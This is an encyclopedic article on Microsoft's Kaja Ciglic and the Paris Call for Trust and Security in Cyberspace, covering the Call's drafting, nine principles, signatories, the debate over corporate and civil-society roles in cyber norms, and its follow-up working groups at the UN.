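# Kaja Ciglic and the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace

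## The Paris Call, its nine principles and its signatories

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace is a voluntary declaration of nine cybersecurity principles. France launched it in November 2018 for governments, companies and civil society organisations to endorse. Kaja Ciglic heads the Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy team at Microsoft, which helped launch the Call. In Microsoft's *Cyberspace and the future of global diplomacy*, she describes diplomacy that includes companies and civil society as critical to dealing with firms that sell hacking tools.

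### The stalled UN talks and Microsoft's two proposals

A cyber norm is a shared expectation, usually not legally binding, about how states or others should behave in cyberspace. From 2004, the main forum for drafting such norms was the UN's series of Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE), small groups that worked by consensus. The group that reported in 2015 recommended eleven voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour. For instance, states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from their own territory. *Non-State Actors and Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace* (Eggenschwiler, 2020) describes how research groups began working out what the eleven norms meant in practice, which became more urgent when the next GGE ended in 2017 without an agreed report.

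That group had 25 members. In *Regulation of Cybersecurity*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Morvicová traces the group's failure to disagreement over the right to self-defence and over whether international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies to cyber operations. These issues bear on when a state may answer a cyberattack with force and what limits it must then respect.

In February 2017, before the group broke up, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for something more ambitious, a Digital Geneva Convention. Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms* summarises it as a commitment by governments to avoid attacks on the private sector or critical infrastructure and to stop hacking to steal intellectual property. Under further clauses listed in *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, governments would report software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling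 them, and would show restraint in building cyberweapons. These commitments would have been legally binding. An independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have investigated attacks and published evidence of which country was behind them, and technology companies would have become a neutral "digital Switzerland". Morvicová writes that governments did not welcome a company proposing treaties, and critics objected that Microsoft had picked the parts of humanitarian law that suited it.

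Three months later, the WannaCry worm used a flaw in Windows to spread through hundreds of thousands of computers, and it badly disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft therefore had a direct stake in the subject.

In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other firms (according to Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft’s Tech Accord*) founded the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which needed no government's consent. They promised to protect all their customers whatever an attacker's motive, and not to help any government mount an offensive cyberattack, according to the World Economic Forum's *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks* (2018). This was in effect the "digital Switzerland" part of the convention without the treaty. The coalition now has more than 160 members.

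### The launch, and what Microsoft did before it

President Emmanuel Macron launched the Call on 12 November 2018 at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, held at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. His foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, had presented it earlier that day at the first Paris Peace Forum, according to the French Embassy in China's *Cybersecurity* page. Macron wanted an alternative to what he called "a Californian Internet and a Chinese Internet", meaning one that Silicon Valley manages as a technical matter and one that authoritarian states control.

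Smith himself gave the most concrete account of Microsoft's part in the Call. In *Microsoft president says defending democracy is a big cybersecurity challenge*, an Irish Times interview from the time of the launch, he said the company began working with Macron's government in May 2018, after the organisers of the Peace Forum had put out a call for projects. *Avoiding A World War Web* (Laudrain, 2018) cites a Le Monde report that Microsoft first sought French backing for the Tech Accord. French officials thought the Accord too narrow and too centred on industry, and saw a chance to lead on something wider.

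Accounts agree that Microsoft helped shape the Call but differ on how large its role was. The French foreign ministry negotiated the content directly with Microsoft, according to Le Monde's *Microsoft : « Aujourd'hui, la technologie est utilisée pour s'attaquer à la démocratie »* (2018). A Wired article that circulated under the heading *Paris Call For Trust and Security in Cyberspace* cites Microsoft as saying that it worked closely with the French government to craft the text. The Hill, quoted in CircleID's *Paris cyber agreement has grown to more than 450 signatories* (2018), credited the company with "a leading role". Morvicová goes further and writes that Microsoft and the French government jointly drafted the Call, but her source is the Wired article, so this is not independent confirmation. The digital rights group Access Now also helped with the draft, according to Meyer's *What Is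 the 'Paris Call?'* (2018).

Microsoft claimed a smaller role in public. Its launch-day statement, *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018), presented the company as one of 370 signatories and did not mention any drafting. Ciglic's colleague Nemanja Malisevic has since said only that Microsoft "helped launch" the Call.

Press reporting and Microsoft's own recollection support the claim that the company helped shape the text, but none of these accounts identifies a sentence that Microsoft supplied or one that French officials removed. There is even less evidence about Microsoft's role in recruiting signatories. Smith visited six countries in the week before the launch, on what he called "almost a campaign-style trip", but he did not say that he was asking ministers to sign. The clearest evidence is the French Foreign Ministry's *Liste des soutiens à l’Appel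 de Paris* (2018), the official list of supporters on launch day, which shows the Tech Accord as a single block of 70 companies. Microsoft's coalition plainly brought in a good share of the corporate names, but it is unknown whether Microsoft brought in any governments.

### The nine principles

The French Foreign Ministry published the official English text, which is a few pages long. The preamble reaffirms that international law, including humanitarian law, applies to states' use of information technology. Every government that signs the Call accepts this, though it was one of the points on which the GGE had failed to agree a year earlier.

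The Paris Call then lists its principles as aims for which supporters affirm their "willingness to work together". The subject is "we" throughout, and only the eighth principle singles out a particular group, so responsibility for acting on the others falls to whoever is in a position to do so.

1. Prevent, and recover from, malicious activity that threatens or causes significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm to people and critical infrastructure. This concerns governments, as possible attackers and as defenders, and the firms that run the infrastructure. In Axios' *U.S. hasn't signed cyber principles — yet* it becomes a rule that countries should never release malware of the WannaCry kind.
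2. Prevent intentional and substantial damage to the "public core" of the internet. The idea comes from the Leiden scholar Dennis Broeders, who, as Eggenschwiler explains, meant the main protocols and infrastructure and left out the content they carry. Broeders addressed his norm to states. Here network operators share the task.
3. Strengthen the capacity to stop foreign actors from undermining elections through malicious cyber activity. The work falls mostly to governments and to the companies whose systems parties and election offices use. In Microsoft's *Paris Call*, a blog post from November 2019, the company described the protection of elections as the only commitment that went beyond norms the United States had already endorsed.
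4. Prevent the theft of intellectual property by digital means where the intent is to give companies a competitive advantage. This is aimed at states that spy for their own industries and at firms that would profit. The condition about intent leaves ordinary political and military espionage alone.
5. Develop ways to stop the spread of malicious tools and practices. Governments that buy or license hacking tools can act on this, and so can the companies that make them. Ciglic has called the firms in this trade, cyber mercenaries, a serious global threat.
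6. Strengthen the security of digital products and services throughout their life cycle and supply chain. This is work for manufacturers, software vendors and their suppliers.
7. Support efforts towards "advanced cyber hygiene" for all actors. Hygiene here means routine good practice, such as installing updates promptly, and it concerns everyone who runs a computer system.
8. Take steps to prevent non-state actors, companies included, from hacking back. Governments have to take the steps and private parties have to hold off.
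9. Promote the acceptance and implementation of international norms of responsible behaviour, along with confidence-building measures, which are arrangements such as contact points between governments that lower the risk of misunderstanding. States negotiate these, and other supporters can press for them.

None of the nine principles is worded as a promise to refrain from something. Their verbs are prevent, strengthen, develop, support and promote. A government that runs cyber operations could endorse the whole list without formally giving any of them up, and Laudrain noted at the time that espionage and state-led offensive operations were "clearly absent". He thought this restraint made wide support more likely, which seems right, but it also means that signing proves less than it would under a stricter text.

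The eighth principle is the closest to a rule that can be applied to a specific case. Suppose a freight company discovers that intruders have copied its customer records, and its engineers trace the data to a server abroad. They have a password that would let them in. Using it to delete the stolen files or knock the server out would be hacking back. Under principle 8, a company that supports the Call should not do this, and a government that supports it should take steps to stop the company. The usual reason is the risk of collateral damage, since the server may well belong to a clinic whose machines the intruders hijacked, and the engineers cannot be sure from outside.

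The company can still cut off the affected machines, restore its systems from backups, hand its logs to the police and tell the software vendor about the flaw, which fits the preamble's encouragement of coordinated disclosure. Hiring a security firm to break in on its behalf would breach the principle, because the wording covers hacking back for the purposes of "other non-State actors" as well as one's own. But the wording does not cover a firm that a government hires for the same job. Laudrain reads the principle as expressing most states' wish to keep hostile acts in cyberspace for themselves. The text does not define hacking back, so supporters could disagree in good faith about milder measures, such as planting a beacon in one's own files that reports where a thief has taken them.

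If the freight company goes ahead anyway, it may have broken a computer crime law somewhere. Under the Call itself nothing happens.

### What signing involves, and who has signed

States, local governments, companies and civil society organisations can all sign the Paris Call, and all sign the same text. The Call's home page, *For trust and security in cyberspace*, says supporters commit to work together to adopt responsible behaviour and to apply in cyberspace the principles that hold in the physical world. The commitment creates no legal duty. Canada, which backed the Call from the first day, describes it in the government's *Frequently asked questions* (2020) as "a nonbinding declaration".

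The text has no reporting requirement, no monitoring body, no penalty and no procedure for expelling anyone. Its only provision for follow-up was an agreement to meet again at two conferences in 2019. Macron suggested that the Internet Governance Forum should monitor implementation, under the direct supervision of the UN Secretary-General, but the text does not include this.

Because the bar was so low, the list grew quickly at first. The French government counted 51 states on launch day, and Laudrain counted 57 three weeks later. Microsoft reported that by November 2019 there were 74 states and more than 1,000 supporters in all, nearly three times the original number. (Canada's figure for 2020, over 95 governments, is presumably higher because it includes regional and local ones.) In February 2021 the German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* put the total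 at 1,174, made up of 79 states, 33 public authorities, 374 civil society bodies and 688 companies. The Paris Peace Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* gives 80 states and over 1,200 supporters for November 2021. Recruitment has all but stopped since 2021, and the latest count on the Call's own site is 1,213, made up of 81 states, 36 public authorities, 390 civil society bodies and 706 companies.

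The United States, Russia and China did not sign the Call in 2018, and Axios' *More than 50 nations, but not U.S., sign onto cybersecurity pact* also lists Iran, North Korea, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Australia as absent. India and Brazil were missing too, which worried Laudrain more because he thought the great powers were unlikely to join and the Call needed large emerging states to gain support at the UN. Axios offered two explanations for the American absence, which were its reporter's inferences and not a stated American position: President Trump's preference for bilateral deals, and the reluctance of countries with strong offensive capabilities to accept even nonbinding limits.

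Australia and the United States have since signed. Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2021, when the European Union also joined in its own right. As of mid-2025, the Paris Call's *The supporters* did not list Russia, China, India, Brazil, Israel, Iran, North Korea or Saudi Arabia among the states. But anyone can sign, and some supporters come from these countries, including the Brazilian state of São Paulo, a cybersecurity centre in the Indian state of Karnataka, and the Chinese company Huawei, which had not signed at the launch.

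The mid-2025 list still included the United States, and there is no public sign that the second Trump administration has withdrawn its endorsement. The Paris Call was not among the 66 international bodies that the president ordered the United States to leave on 7 January 2026, although the full list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes two closely related ones, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the Freedom Online Coalition.

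That omission is weak evidence of continued support. The review behind the order covered organisations the United States belongs to and treaties it has joined, so a declaration with no membership or dues may not have come up. Better evidence comes from *Resetting Cyber Relations with the United States* (Pawlak and Painter, 2026). Painter, who once coordinated cyber policy at the State Department, and Pawlak find that the United States still backs voluntary, nonbinding norms even as it gives up its leading role in the institutions around them. The order left the review open, so further withdrawals remain possible.

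## Should companies and civil society have a say in cyber norms?

Anyone could sign the Paris Call, but only states decide on cyber norms at the UN. Ciglic wants states to hear from outsiders before they decide. Sceptics doubt that a company with Microsoft's interests should have much influence over rules about war and peace.

### Ciglic's career and her part in the Call

Ciglic came to the subject from corporate public affairs. She worked on clients' regulatory and antitrust problems at the consultancy APCO Worldwide in Brussels, then led its technology practice in Seattle, according to *Kaja Ciglic*, a profile from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) that lists her as a steering committee member. An early Microsoft biography, ITU's *Kaja Ciglic*, gives her title as senior cybersecurity strategist, focused on critical infrastructure. She later led the company's international cybersecurity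 policy work and by September 2020 had moved to digital diplomacy, her current field.

Kaja Ciglic has promoted the Paris Call in blog posts and in an academic article, *A multi-stakeholder foundation for peace in cyberspace* (Ciglic and Hering, 2021), which treats it as one of several initiatives that developed outside the UN. No known account credits her with drafting or negotiating the Call. The rest of the record concerns her employer, Microsoft, which co-chaired the Call's working group on cyber norms with the security firm F-Secure and the University of Florence, according to the group's final report (Paris Call, 2021).

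### Her case for wider participation

Handler (2021) asked five specialists what sets cyber diplomacy apart for *The 5×5*, a question-and-answer series from the Atlantic Council. Ciglic answered that a borderless, interconnected internet is too complex for any single country, company or organisation to manage, so countering state cyberattacks takes cooperation among everyone with a stake in it. *The future of cyberspace* (Ciglic and Hering, 2020) argues that ordinary bargaining between states is poorly suited to the problem because victims struggle to identify an attacker, and struggle more to tie the attacker to a government, and because any point of connection can also be a border with an adversary.

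Ciglic described cyberspace as "largely owned and operated by the private sector" in an August 2021 Microsoft post, *The next chapter of cyber diplomacy at the United Nations beckons*. A government can promise to protect its hospitals, but other people write the software, run the servers and release the patches.

Companies also see attacks that governments may miss. In *Protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks*, a post about the early months of the war in Ukraine, Ciglic and Ott reported that Microsoft had detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organisations in Ukraine and 42 allied countries. Diplomats need this kind of information to tell whether states are keeping their promises.

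She concludes that cyber diplomacy is "the first real multistakeholder diplomacy". "First" is an overstatement. The Red Cross has helped shape the laws of war since the nineteenth century, and campaigners did much to bring about the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Cyber diplomacy is unusual in how much of the contested territory belongs to private firms.

Owning the networks is also a stronger reason to consult companies than to let them influence what states may do to one another. Governments have good reason to ask a company that runs a network what it has seen and which rules would work in practice. But ownership is no reason to include civil society, which mostly doesn't run networks. Civil society's claim has to rest on the interests of the people whom attacks and surveillance harm. Ciglic makes that point separately in the 2021 post, which asks states to put citizens at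 the heart of the talks and to protect their rights online as they do offline. Her practical request there was modest. She wanted the UN to set minimum standards for consulting non-governmental groups, both in writing and in person.

Her most concrete example comes from Microsoft's *Multistakeholder cooperation to protect water sector from growing threats* (2023). The United States has more than 100,000 water and wastewater utilities, and the smaller ones have little to spend on security. Attackers had just hit utilities in Pennsylvania and Texas. Microsoft and a policy group, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, held roundtables with water operators, technology experts and federal agencies, including the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. They then published separate recommendations for legislatures, regulators and operators. Microsoft also helped start a coaching scheme for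 smaller utilities. Ciglic cited the Paris Call to support her view that no sector can protect such services alone.

This argument is persuasive about defence, since diplomats cannot secure a pumping station, but it has less bearing on who should write norms. In the same post, Ciglic asks governments to commit publicly to leaving water, energy, food and medical networks alone, and only governments can make that commitment.

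In the April 2026 interview *AI is speeding up nation-state cyber programs*, Help Net Security asked Ciglic what one thing she would redesign about how democracies coordinate cyber policy. She chose to replace task forces that officials assemble after a crisis with standing arrangements that connect governments and "trusted private-sector operators" beforehand. She said the main obstacle is trust, because governments and companies hesitate to share sensitive information across borders and sectors. These arrangements have the advantage of speed, but somebody has to decide which operators count as trusted, and civil society has no place in them. Cooperation can also include fewer outsiders as it gets closer to live operations.

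### "A voice, not a vote"

In his joint Microsoft interview with Ciglic, Malisevic credits Brad Smith with saying that industry and civil society should have "a voice, not a vote". States would hear from people with years of experience in the field, then decide for themselves. Microsoft cannot propose a treaty or ask for changes to the text in formal negotiations between states, so it has to persuade governments to adopt its positions.

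Ciglic and Ott describe a year-long project in which Microsoft worked with the Slovenian and Czech governments, academics and civil society groups on how to protect critical infrastructure. Microsoft published the resulting reports the week the UN's Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), a forum on cyber issues for all member states, met in New York. Microsoft and the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation that helps NGOs defend themselves online, also bring small groups of diplomats and policy experts together for private discussions. Geneva Graduate Institute's *CyberPeace Conversations* (2026) describes these discussions as candid. They take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

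None of this is improper, and diplomats need places to talk through unfinished ideas. But when a government adopts a company's wording, it enters the negotiation under the government's name, and outsiders may never learn where it came from.

The formula does not fit the Paris Call itself either, since Microsoft helped shape the text and then signed it on the same terms as France. Liebetrau and Monsees (2023), in *Assembling Publics*, call this "(informal) co-authorship", citing earlier scholarship. A consultancy may also have been involved. In *Developing and securing multilateral agreement on global cyber norms*, DGA Group claims to have drafted a set of nonbinding norms and built a coalition behind them for "a global technology company", in a programme that ended with the launch of the Call. It does not name the client. Microsoft is the obvious candidate, but that is an inference, and a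 consultancy advertising its services has reason to exaggerate its role.

### The case for leaving norms to states

These norms limit what states may do to one another, sometimes by force, and governments command the armed forces and intelligence agencies that would have to obey them. If a government misjudges a cyberattack and retaliates against the wrong country, its own people live with the consequences. In a democracy they can vote that government out, but they have no such power over a software vendor, even one that gives good advice.

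People who favour wider participation accept much of this. In HCSS's *Cyberstability Paper Series* (2021), Wolfgang Kleinwächter, who sees no alternative to a multistakeholder approach in governing the internet, writes that problems of peace and security are "first of all a governmental affair". He sees the difficulty as involving others in the UN's work regularly and meaningfully. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Call community, likewise expect meetings between governments to remain primary, with more outside input over time.

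Russia and China go much further and would like to move internet governance into a setting where sovereign states set the direction (Broeders and van den Berg, *Governing Cyberspace*, 2020). Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 with a resolution in the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, because it feared an arms race and wanted a treaty banning "information weapons". Western states replied that existing international law already applied.

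Ciglic points out that Russia speaks of "information security" where Western governments speak of cybersecurity, and that Russia and China both want to secure content as well as cables and servers. Regulation then becomes a question of free speech. She is a party to this argument, but the two governments' own proposals support her description. The code of conduct they submitted to the UN in 2011, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, would have had states cooperate in curbing information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. A state that sees foreign content as a threat will see American platforms and human rights groups as part of that threat, and has little reason to want them in negotiations as neutral experts.

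Malisevic says more bluntly that such governments want "treaties that protect states from people". That may well be their motive, but it does not refute the point about accountability, which a small democracy with no technology giants of its own could make sincerely.

### Commercial interests and unequal voices

Scholars of international relations use the term "norm entrepreneur" for someone who tries to persuade others to adopt a new standard of behaviour. Most of the classic examples are campaign groups trying to change what states do. Companies that take up the role usually write standards for their own industry, sometimes to head off regulation. Hurel and Lobato, in *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, find that Microsoft offered its own practices as a model for other firms, but also set up a diplomacy team, published policy papers and tried to change the conduct of states. They ask why success in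 selling software should give a company standing in diplomacy. Governments accept Microsoft's expertise more readily than its legitimacy as a maker of norms.

In a chapter of Broeders and van den Berg's edited volume, Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez explain why a software company would want the role. They begin in 2007, when Microsoft became the first company to join PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. Edward Snowden's leaks made this public in 2013, while Microsoft was advertising with the line "Your privacy is our priority". Within months the company had joined its competitors in calling for limits on surveillance, and Smith was comparing government snooping to malware.

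Gorwa and Peez see the later diplomacy as a continuation of this effort to win back trust. They add a second motive, since a firm that has accepted a costly standard gains when its rivals have to meet it too. They think Microsoft wanted "the seat at the head of the table". They rely on public statements and offer this as one reading of events, though the timing fits it well. Even if they are right about the motives, a sponsor's profit doesn't make a norm against attacking hospitals any worse.

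Self-interest does more harm when it affects which norms a company chooses to promote. When Microsoft published proposed norms in 2015, some officials asked why it had written rules for states and none for its own industry, according to War on the Rocks. Its 2016 paper covered industry as well, and the Tech Accord later brought in other firms. But companies wrote the Accord for themselves, and Gorwa and Peez noticed that its promise not to help with attacks protects only "innocent citizens and enterprises", so signatories could still help one state attack another. Hurel and Lobato also report the complaint that insecure software causes some of the vulnerabilities at issue. A software company would rather discuss attackers than flaws in its own products. The Paris Call addresses this problem better than the Digital Geneva Convention did, since its sixth principle asks for secure products.

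Liebetrau and Monsees argue that when Microsoft presents itself as the "first responder" to state attacks, it turns citizens into users, whose security depends partly on a service agreement. Such an agreement gives them only the protection it specifies, not the protection a citizen can demand from the state as a right. They also credit the company with putting problems on the international agenda that national politics could not handle.

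Permission to take part does little for an organisation that cannot pay for the flight to New York. Elaine Korzak of Stanford University, another of the specialists in Handler's series, found that Microsoft and human rights groups were active in the OEWG talks of 2019 to 2021, but companies and civil society organisations from the Global South were largely absent. The Paris Call community has a similar imbalance. When Rice and Lindsey Curtet surveyed it in early 2025, their 50 respondents came from 20 countries but mostly from Europe and North America. Ciglic observes that many countries want practical help so badly that they may agree to anything that looks useful, and she warns that some states exploit this. A large vendor offering tools and training could benefit from the same need.

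Microsoft also helps fund some of the forums where these discussions happen. It has been a strategic partner of the Paris Peace Forum, the French non-profit that hosts the Call's secretariat, since 2018, the year the Call launched. Rice and Lindsey Curtet thank Microsoft as a benefactor for money and staff time, alongside the security firms Trend Micro and WithSecure, which joined in 2024, but they do not give amounts. Liebetrau and Monsees note that Microsoft also sponsored the CyberPeace Institute. A German Marshall Fund (2019) paper urging a multistakeholder model for UN cyber talks was the product of a partnership with Microsoft, according to the paper's publisher.

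There is no evidence that Microsoft dictated any of these organisations' conclusions, and civil society groups in this field have few other sources of money on that scale. But when a company, a forum, an institute and a think tank all call for wider participation, a diplomat could easily mistake them for four independent voices.

### Microsoft's reply

Malisevic says that the company's work "has never been about taking decision-making power away from states". Digital Peace Now, a campaign that Microsoft started, similarly argued in Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Multistakeholderism* that no one is asking for states' powers, but that a world that silences human rights advocates is unacceptable. These statements address the crudest form of the objection, the fear that companies want to govern.

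Ciglic is open about Microsoft's commercial interest, saying that people will use cyberspace if they trust it, and "that helps Microsoft do business in this space". It also helps competitors, Ciglic adds, "and that's okay". Ciglic puts more weight on duty, saying that a company with so many users has a responsibility to use its data and insights to keep them safe. The admission of commercial interest is to Microsoft's credit, and it is a sufficient answer for much of the agenda, because Microsoft, its customers and most governments all lose when a worm like WannaCry spreads.

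It is not sufficient when those interests conflict. Stricter liability for insecure software might make users safer at Microsoft's expense. A government that buys Microsoft's cloud services may also be running the cyber operations that a norm is supposed to restrain. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote *Unpacking Cyber Norms* and is now at the British defence institute RUSI, discussed the second problem in RUSI's June 2026 video *Who Rules Cyberspace?*. The video covers how technology companies can stay credible and neutral while serving countries with competing interests. Her guest from Microsoft was John Hering, not Ciglic.

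Companies could easily address part of the objection by publishing the wording they propose and naming the governments they give it to. Other people could then judge whose interests the wording serves. No such public record exists, even for the Paris Call.

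## Do voluntary principles change behaviour?

When France launched the Paris Call in November 2018, several specialists doubted that anybody would follow its principles. In the Washington Examiner's *‘Hot air’ from Paris won’t power the future of cybersecurity*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dismissed the Call as "a lot of hot air" and described the American refusal to sign as "a nice gesture". Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia, liked the aim better but feared that democratic and authoritarian governments were too far apart to agree even on what to discuss. He would have started with liberal democracies alone. The State Department told the newspaper that it supported the Call's objectives but had "reservations with certain elements of the text itself", which it did not specify.

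MIT Technology Review's *France has launched a global cyber arms pact* criticised the agreement because the most important cyber powers had not joined. It also argued that nine principles were too many, and favoured starting with a pact to leave critical infrastructure alone, then building a wider coalition if that held. The United States signed later, which only partly addressed the criticism about missing powers.

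Signing also does not expose a supporter to any penalty. In a legal commentary, Thibault Moulin (2019) noted that the fourth principle, on stealing trade secrets, resembles language in a 2015 agreement between China and the United States. He wrote that it was still debated whether such declarations worked.

### How a norm could work without force

Defenders of voluntary norms say they help states respond to violations, but do not claim that a norm alone stops an attacker. Christopher Painter, the former State Department coordinator, said in Handler's series that a norm gives other states "a rallying point" when somebody breaks it. His example was Washington's demand that Russia deal with the criminal hackers on its territory, which carried more weight because states had already agreed not to shelter them. Elaine Korzak described norms as a benchmark for judging conduct, and saw more governments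 citing them by 2021.

On this account, states agree a rule, a victim works out who broke it, and other governments can then treat the attack as a breach of a common standard instead of one country's grievance. That makes it easier to build a coalition and justify sanctions. But each step can fail. Painter admitted that states had "not been good at holding violators accountable", and Klara Jordan of the CyberPeace Institute said they had not agreed what would count as a violation of some norms. Handler himself judged that the UN's 2015 norms had had little practical impact.

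In the discussion, Ciglic spoke about public attribution, the practice of officially naming the state behind an attack. She said norms signal what is unacceptable, so an attribution should always spell out "which norm was transgressed and how".

Governments had just passed up a chance to do this. In July 2021, two months before her remarks, the United States and its allies accused China of supporting a campaign against Exchange, Microsoft's own email server software. According to The Record, the United States referred to "irresponsible state behavior", and the European Union said the campaign contradicted norms that all UN members had endorsed. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) suggested that the allies could have tested a specific norm, which China had accepted in the UN's expert group that May and which asks states to take reasonable steps to protect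 the integrity of the supply chain.

Citing that norm would have forced a more useful argument. China could have denied the facts or denied that breaking into email servers counts as a supply chain attack, and other states would have learned something about the norm either way. A government that picks a badly fitting norm, however, risks losing the argument. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* is more optimistic about public attribution in general. It presents attribution as a way for countries to express disapproval that can, case by case, shape international practice. The article covers attributions by Western governments and does not test the Paris Call.

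### What the working groups recommended

Supporters of the Call had more control over their own activity. In November 2020 the French foreign ministry announced six working groups, which did most of their work during 2021. According to Paris Call (2021), Group 1 was to recruit supporters and Group 2 to engage emerging countries. Group 3 worked on outsiders' access to the UN talks and Group 4 on international norms. Group 5 was to build an index of stability in cyberspace, and Group 6 to offer supporters practical tools.

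Working Group 4, which Microsoft co-chaired, held workshops on each of the nine principles. Microsoft and the German Marshall Fund ran four accompanying events on healthcare, supply chains, democratic institutions and ransomware. The resulting Paris Call compendium, *Advancing International Cyber Norms*, repeats the advice to involve every kind of stakeholder so often that the specific proposals are easy to miss.

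Some of the group's recommendations would tighten the Call. Principle 8 leaves room for a government to hire a company to hack back, which the group said governments should not do. It also recommended the Tech Accord's definition of hacking back, which is unauthorised access to a protected computer, after an attack, to steal data or otherwise harm the attacker. Under that definition, a company that plants a beacon in its own files is probably not hacking back. For the second principle, the group advised campaigners to say "public core" rather than "critical infrastructure", because countries disagree about what the latter includes and may nationalise infrastructure in a crisis.

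The group wanted the leading norms collected in one document. It also suggested a social responsibility index for vendors of hacking tools, and peer reviews in which states would rate their neighbours' compliance. It argued that a nonbinding norm is still a political commitment, so others may fairly hold a state to account for breaking it.

Elsewhere its members, though working on the Call's behalf, were less sure that voluntary commitments are enough, and Lewis would probably have agreed with them. Discussing how companies handle reports of software flaws, they thought sanctions might eventually be necessary, noting that organisations took data protection much more seriously once the EU's General Data Protection Regulation brought in significant fines. They also questioned whether voluntary cyber hygiene was enough after recent attacks on healthcare.

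### "Fuzzy" norms and a very small survey

The group concluded that existing norms were "fuzzy", and that the people who run critical infrastructure often did not know them. It drew partly on an online survey that Microsoft and the consultancy KPMG ran in May 2021. They aimed it at all of the Call's signatories, then more than 1,000, and asked mostly multiple-choice questions about how organisations put the first principle into practice. The questions followed the EU's new cybersecurity strategy and its planned rules on network security.

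The counts in each of the survey's published charts add up to 19 answers, mostly from the EU, so each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. The organisers reported that a third of respondents had no plan for responding to an incident, but their own chart shows 26%, which would be five organisations. Four in five respondents said that ethical rather than financial considerations lay behind their commitment to norms, but people who choose to answer such a survey are likely to think well of norms and to want to look principled.

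In June 2021 the organisers put similar questions to a workshop with 21 participants. Of those who answered, 89% believed that implementing international norms would help their organisation meet its security goals, and 67% said their organisation had implemented them. These percentages fit nine or eighteen answers, not 21. The answers are the closest the working groups' output comes to data on conduct, but they were self-reported by a few volunteers, and there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

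The finding about fuzziness is still believable, because an operator cannot comply with a norm if nobody can say what it requires. One of the workshop's discussion groups complained that norms were too vague to give practical guidance, and Jordan made a similar point about governments.

### How much access did outsiders win at the UN?

Working Group 3 had a narrower aim, so its success is easier to judge. The Tech Accord chaired the group, which sought better access to the UN's cyber talks for companies, civil society and academics. Ciglic and Hering complained in their 2021 article that the UN's working groups were largely exclusive to a small number of states.

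More than 80 people attended the group's three workshops between May and September 2021. Its study compared nine UN processes that already gave outsiders a role, on subjects from small arms to ageing, and made seven recommendations:

1. Accredit organisations that lack formal consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC).
2. Hold regular exchanges instead of one-off consultations.
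3. Publish agendas and documents in good time.
4. Create clear channels for written and spoken input, with a body such as the UN's disarmament research institute to digest it.
5. Hold online or hybrid meetings as well as meetings in New York.
6. Try other formats, such as a dedicated summit.
7. Involve outsiders in carrying out whatever states agree.

The study appeared in November 2021. That same month Burhan Gafoor, who chaired the second OEWG, proposed keeping the old rules on outside participation. More than 140 signatories, including companies, civil society groups, academics and several states, responded with a letter, according to APC, a network of digital rights organisations. They asked him to admit groups without UN status, to be transparent about states' objections to particular applicants, and to give anyone a state kept out another way to contribute. They also wanted enough time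 for discussion of their views, and remote access for all.

Australia and Canada, which had both taken part in Working Group 3, delivered the letter on 7 December. Its requests overlap heavily with the group's recommendations. APC's account does not mention the group, so only the shared membership and the timing link it to the letter.

The OEWG finished in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. NGOs with ECOSOC status may attend its plenary and review meetings, but everyone else has to apply under a "non-objection" procedure. EU Cyber Direct's *From Lip Service to Leadership* warned before the new body met that this procedure allows individual states to block an applicant.

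States blocked 50 of the 92 applicants in the first round, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. One objection was enough to block an applicant, and the objecting state did not have to give a reason. The chair consulted the objectors, but they did not change their positions. Supporters of the procedure point out that every state had agreed to it.

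The Mechanism's two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping countries build their capabilities, offer a little more. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, from the European think tank interface, describes them as informal and hybrid, which meets the request for remote access. But the groups will share one week a year under current plans, and they can only make recommendations to the plenary. Their first meeting is due on 7–11 December 2026. At the July session, states were still arguing over whether the groups may invite experts whom the plenary's rules exclude.

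The campaign won remote meetings and a formal way for organisations without UN status to take part, but not transparency about objections. Any one government can still block their participation. Working Group 3 cannot take much credit for the thematic groups, since France and the EU had been pressing, as state policy, for a permanent body with its own working groups.

### The cyber mercenary blueprint

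In 2023 the Paris Call community set up another working group, on cyber mercenaries. Its participants included people from Microsoft, the CyberPeace Institute, Chatham House and universities. Monica Ruiz, not Ciglic, represented Microsoft. The group's blueprint, *Taming the Cyber Mercenary Market*, went to the OEWG late that year with a statement from the Paris Peace Forum (2023).

The blueprint accepts that states may have legitimate uses for commercial hacking tools, such as fighting terrorism or organised crime, and proposes regulating the market. It notes civil society's call for an immediate moratorium on surveillance technology but does not endorse it. It recommends that governments set guidelines for their own use of such tools, stop exports to buyers who are likely to abuse them and consider blacklisting firms that violate human rights. It also recommends that companies and governments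 ban sales to non-state buyers, and that governments restrict the jobs former intelligence and military staff can take with spyware vendors. The job restriction is sensible because these vendors recruit from intelligence agencies and the military.

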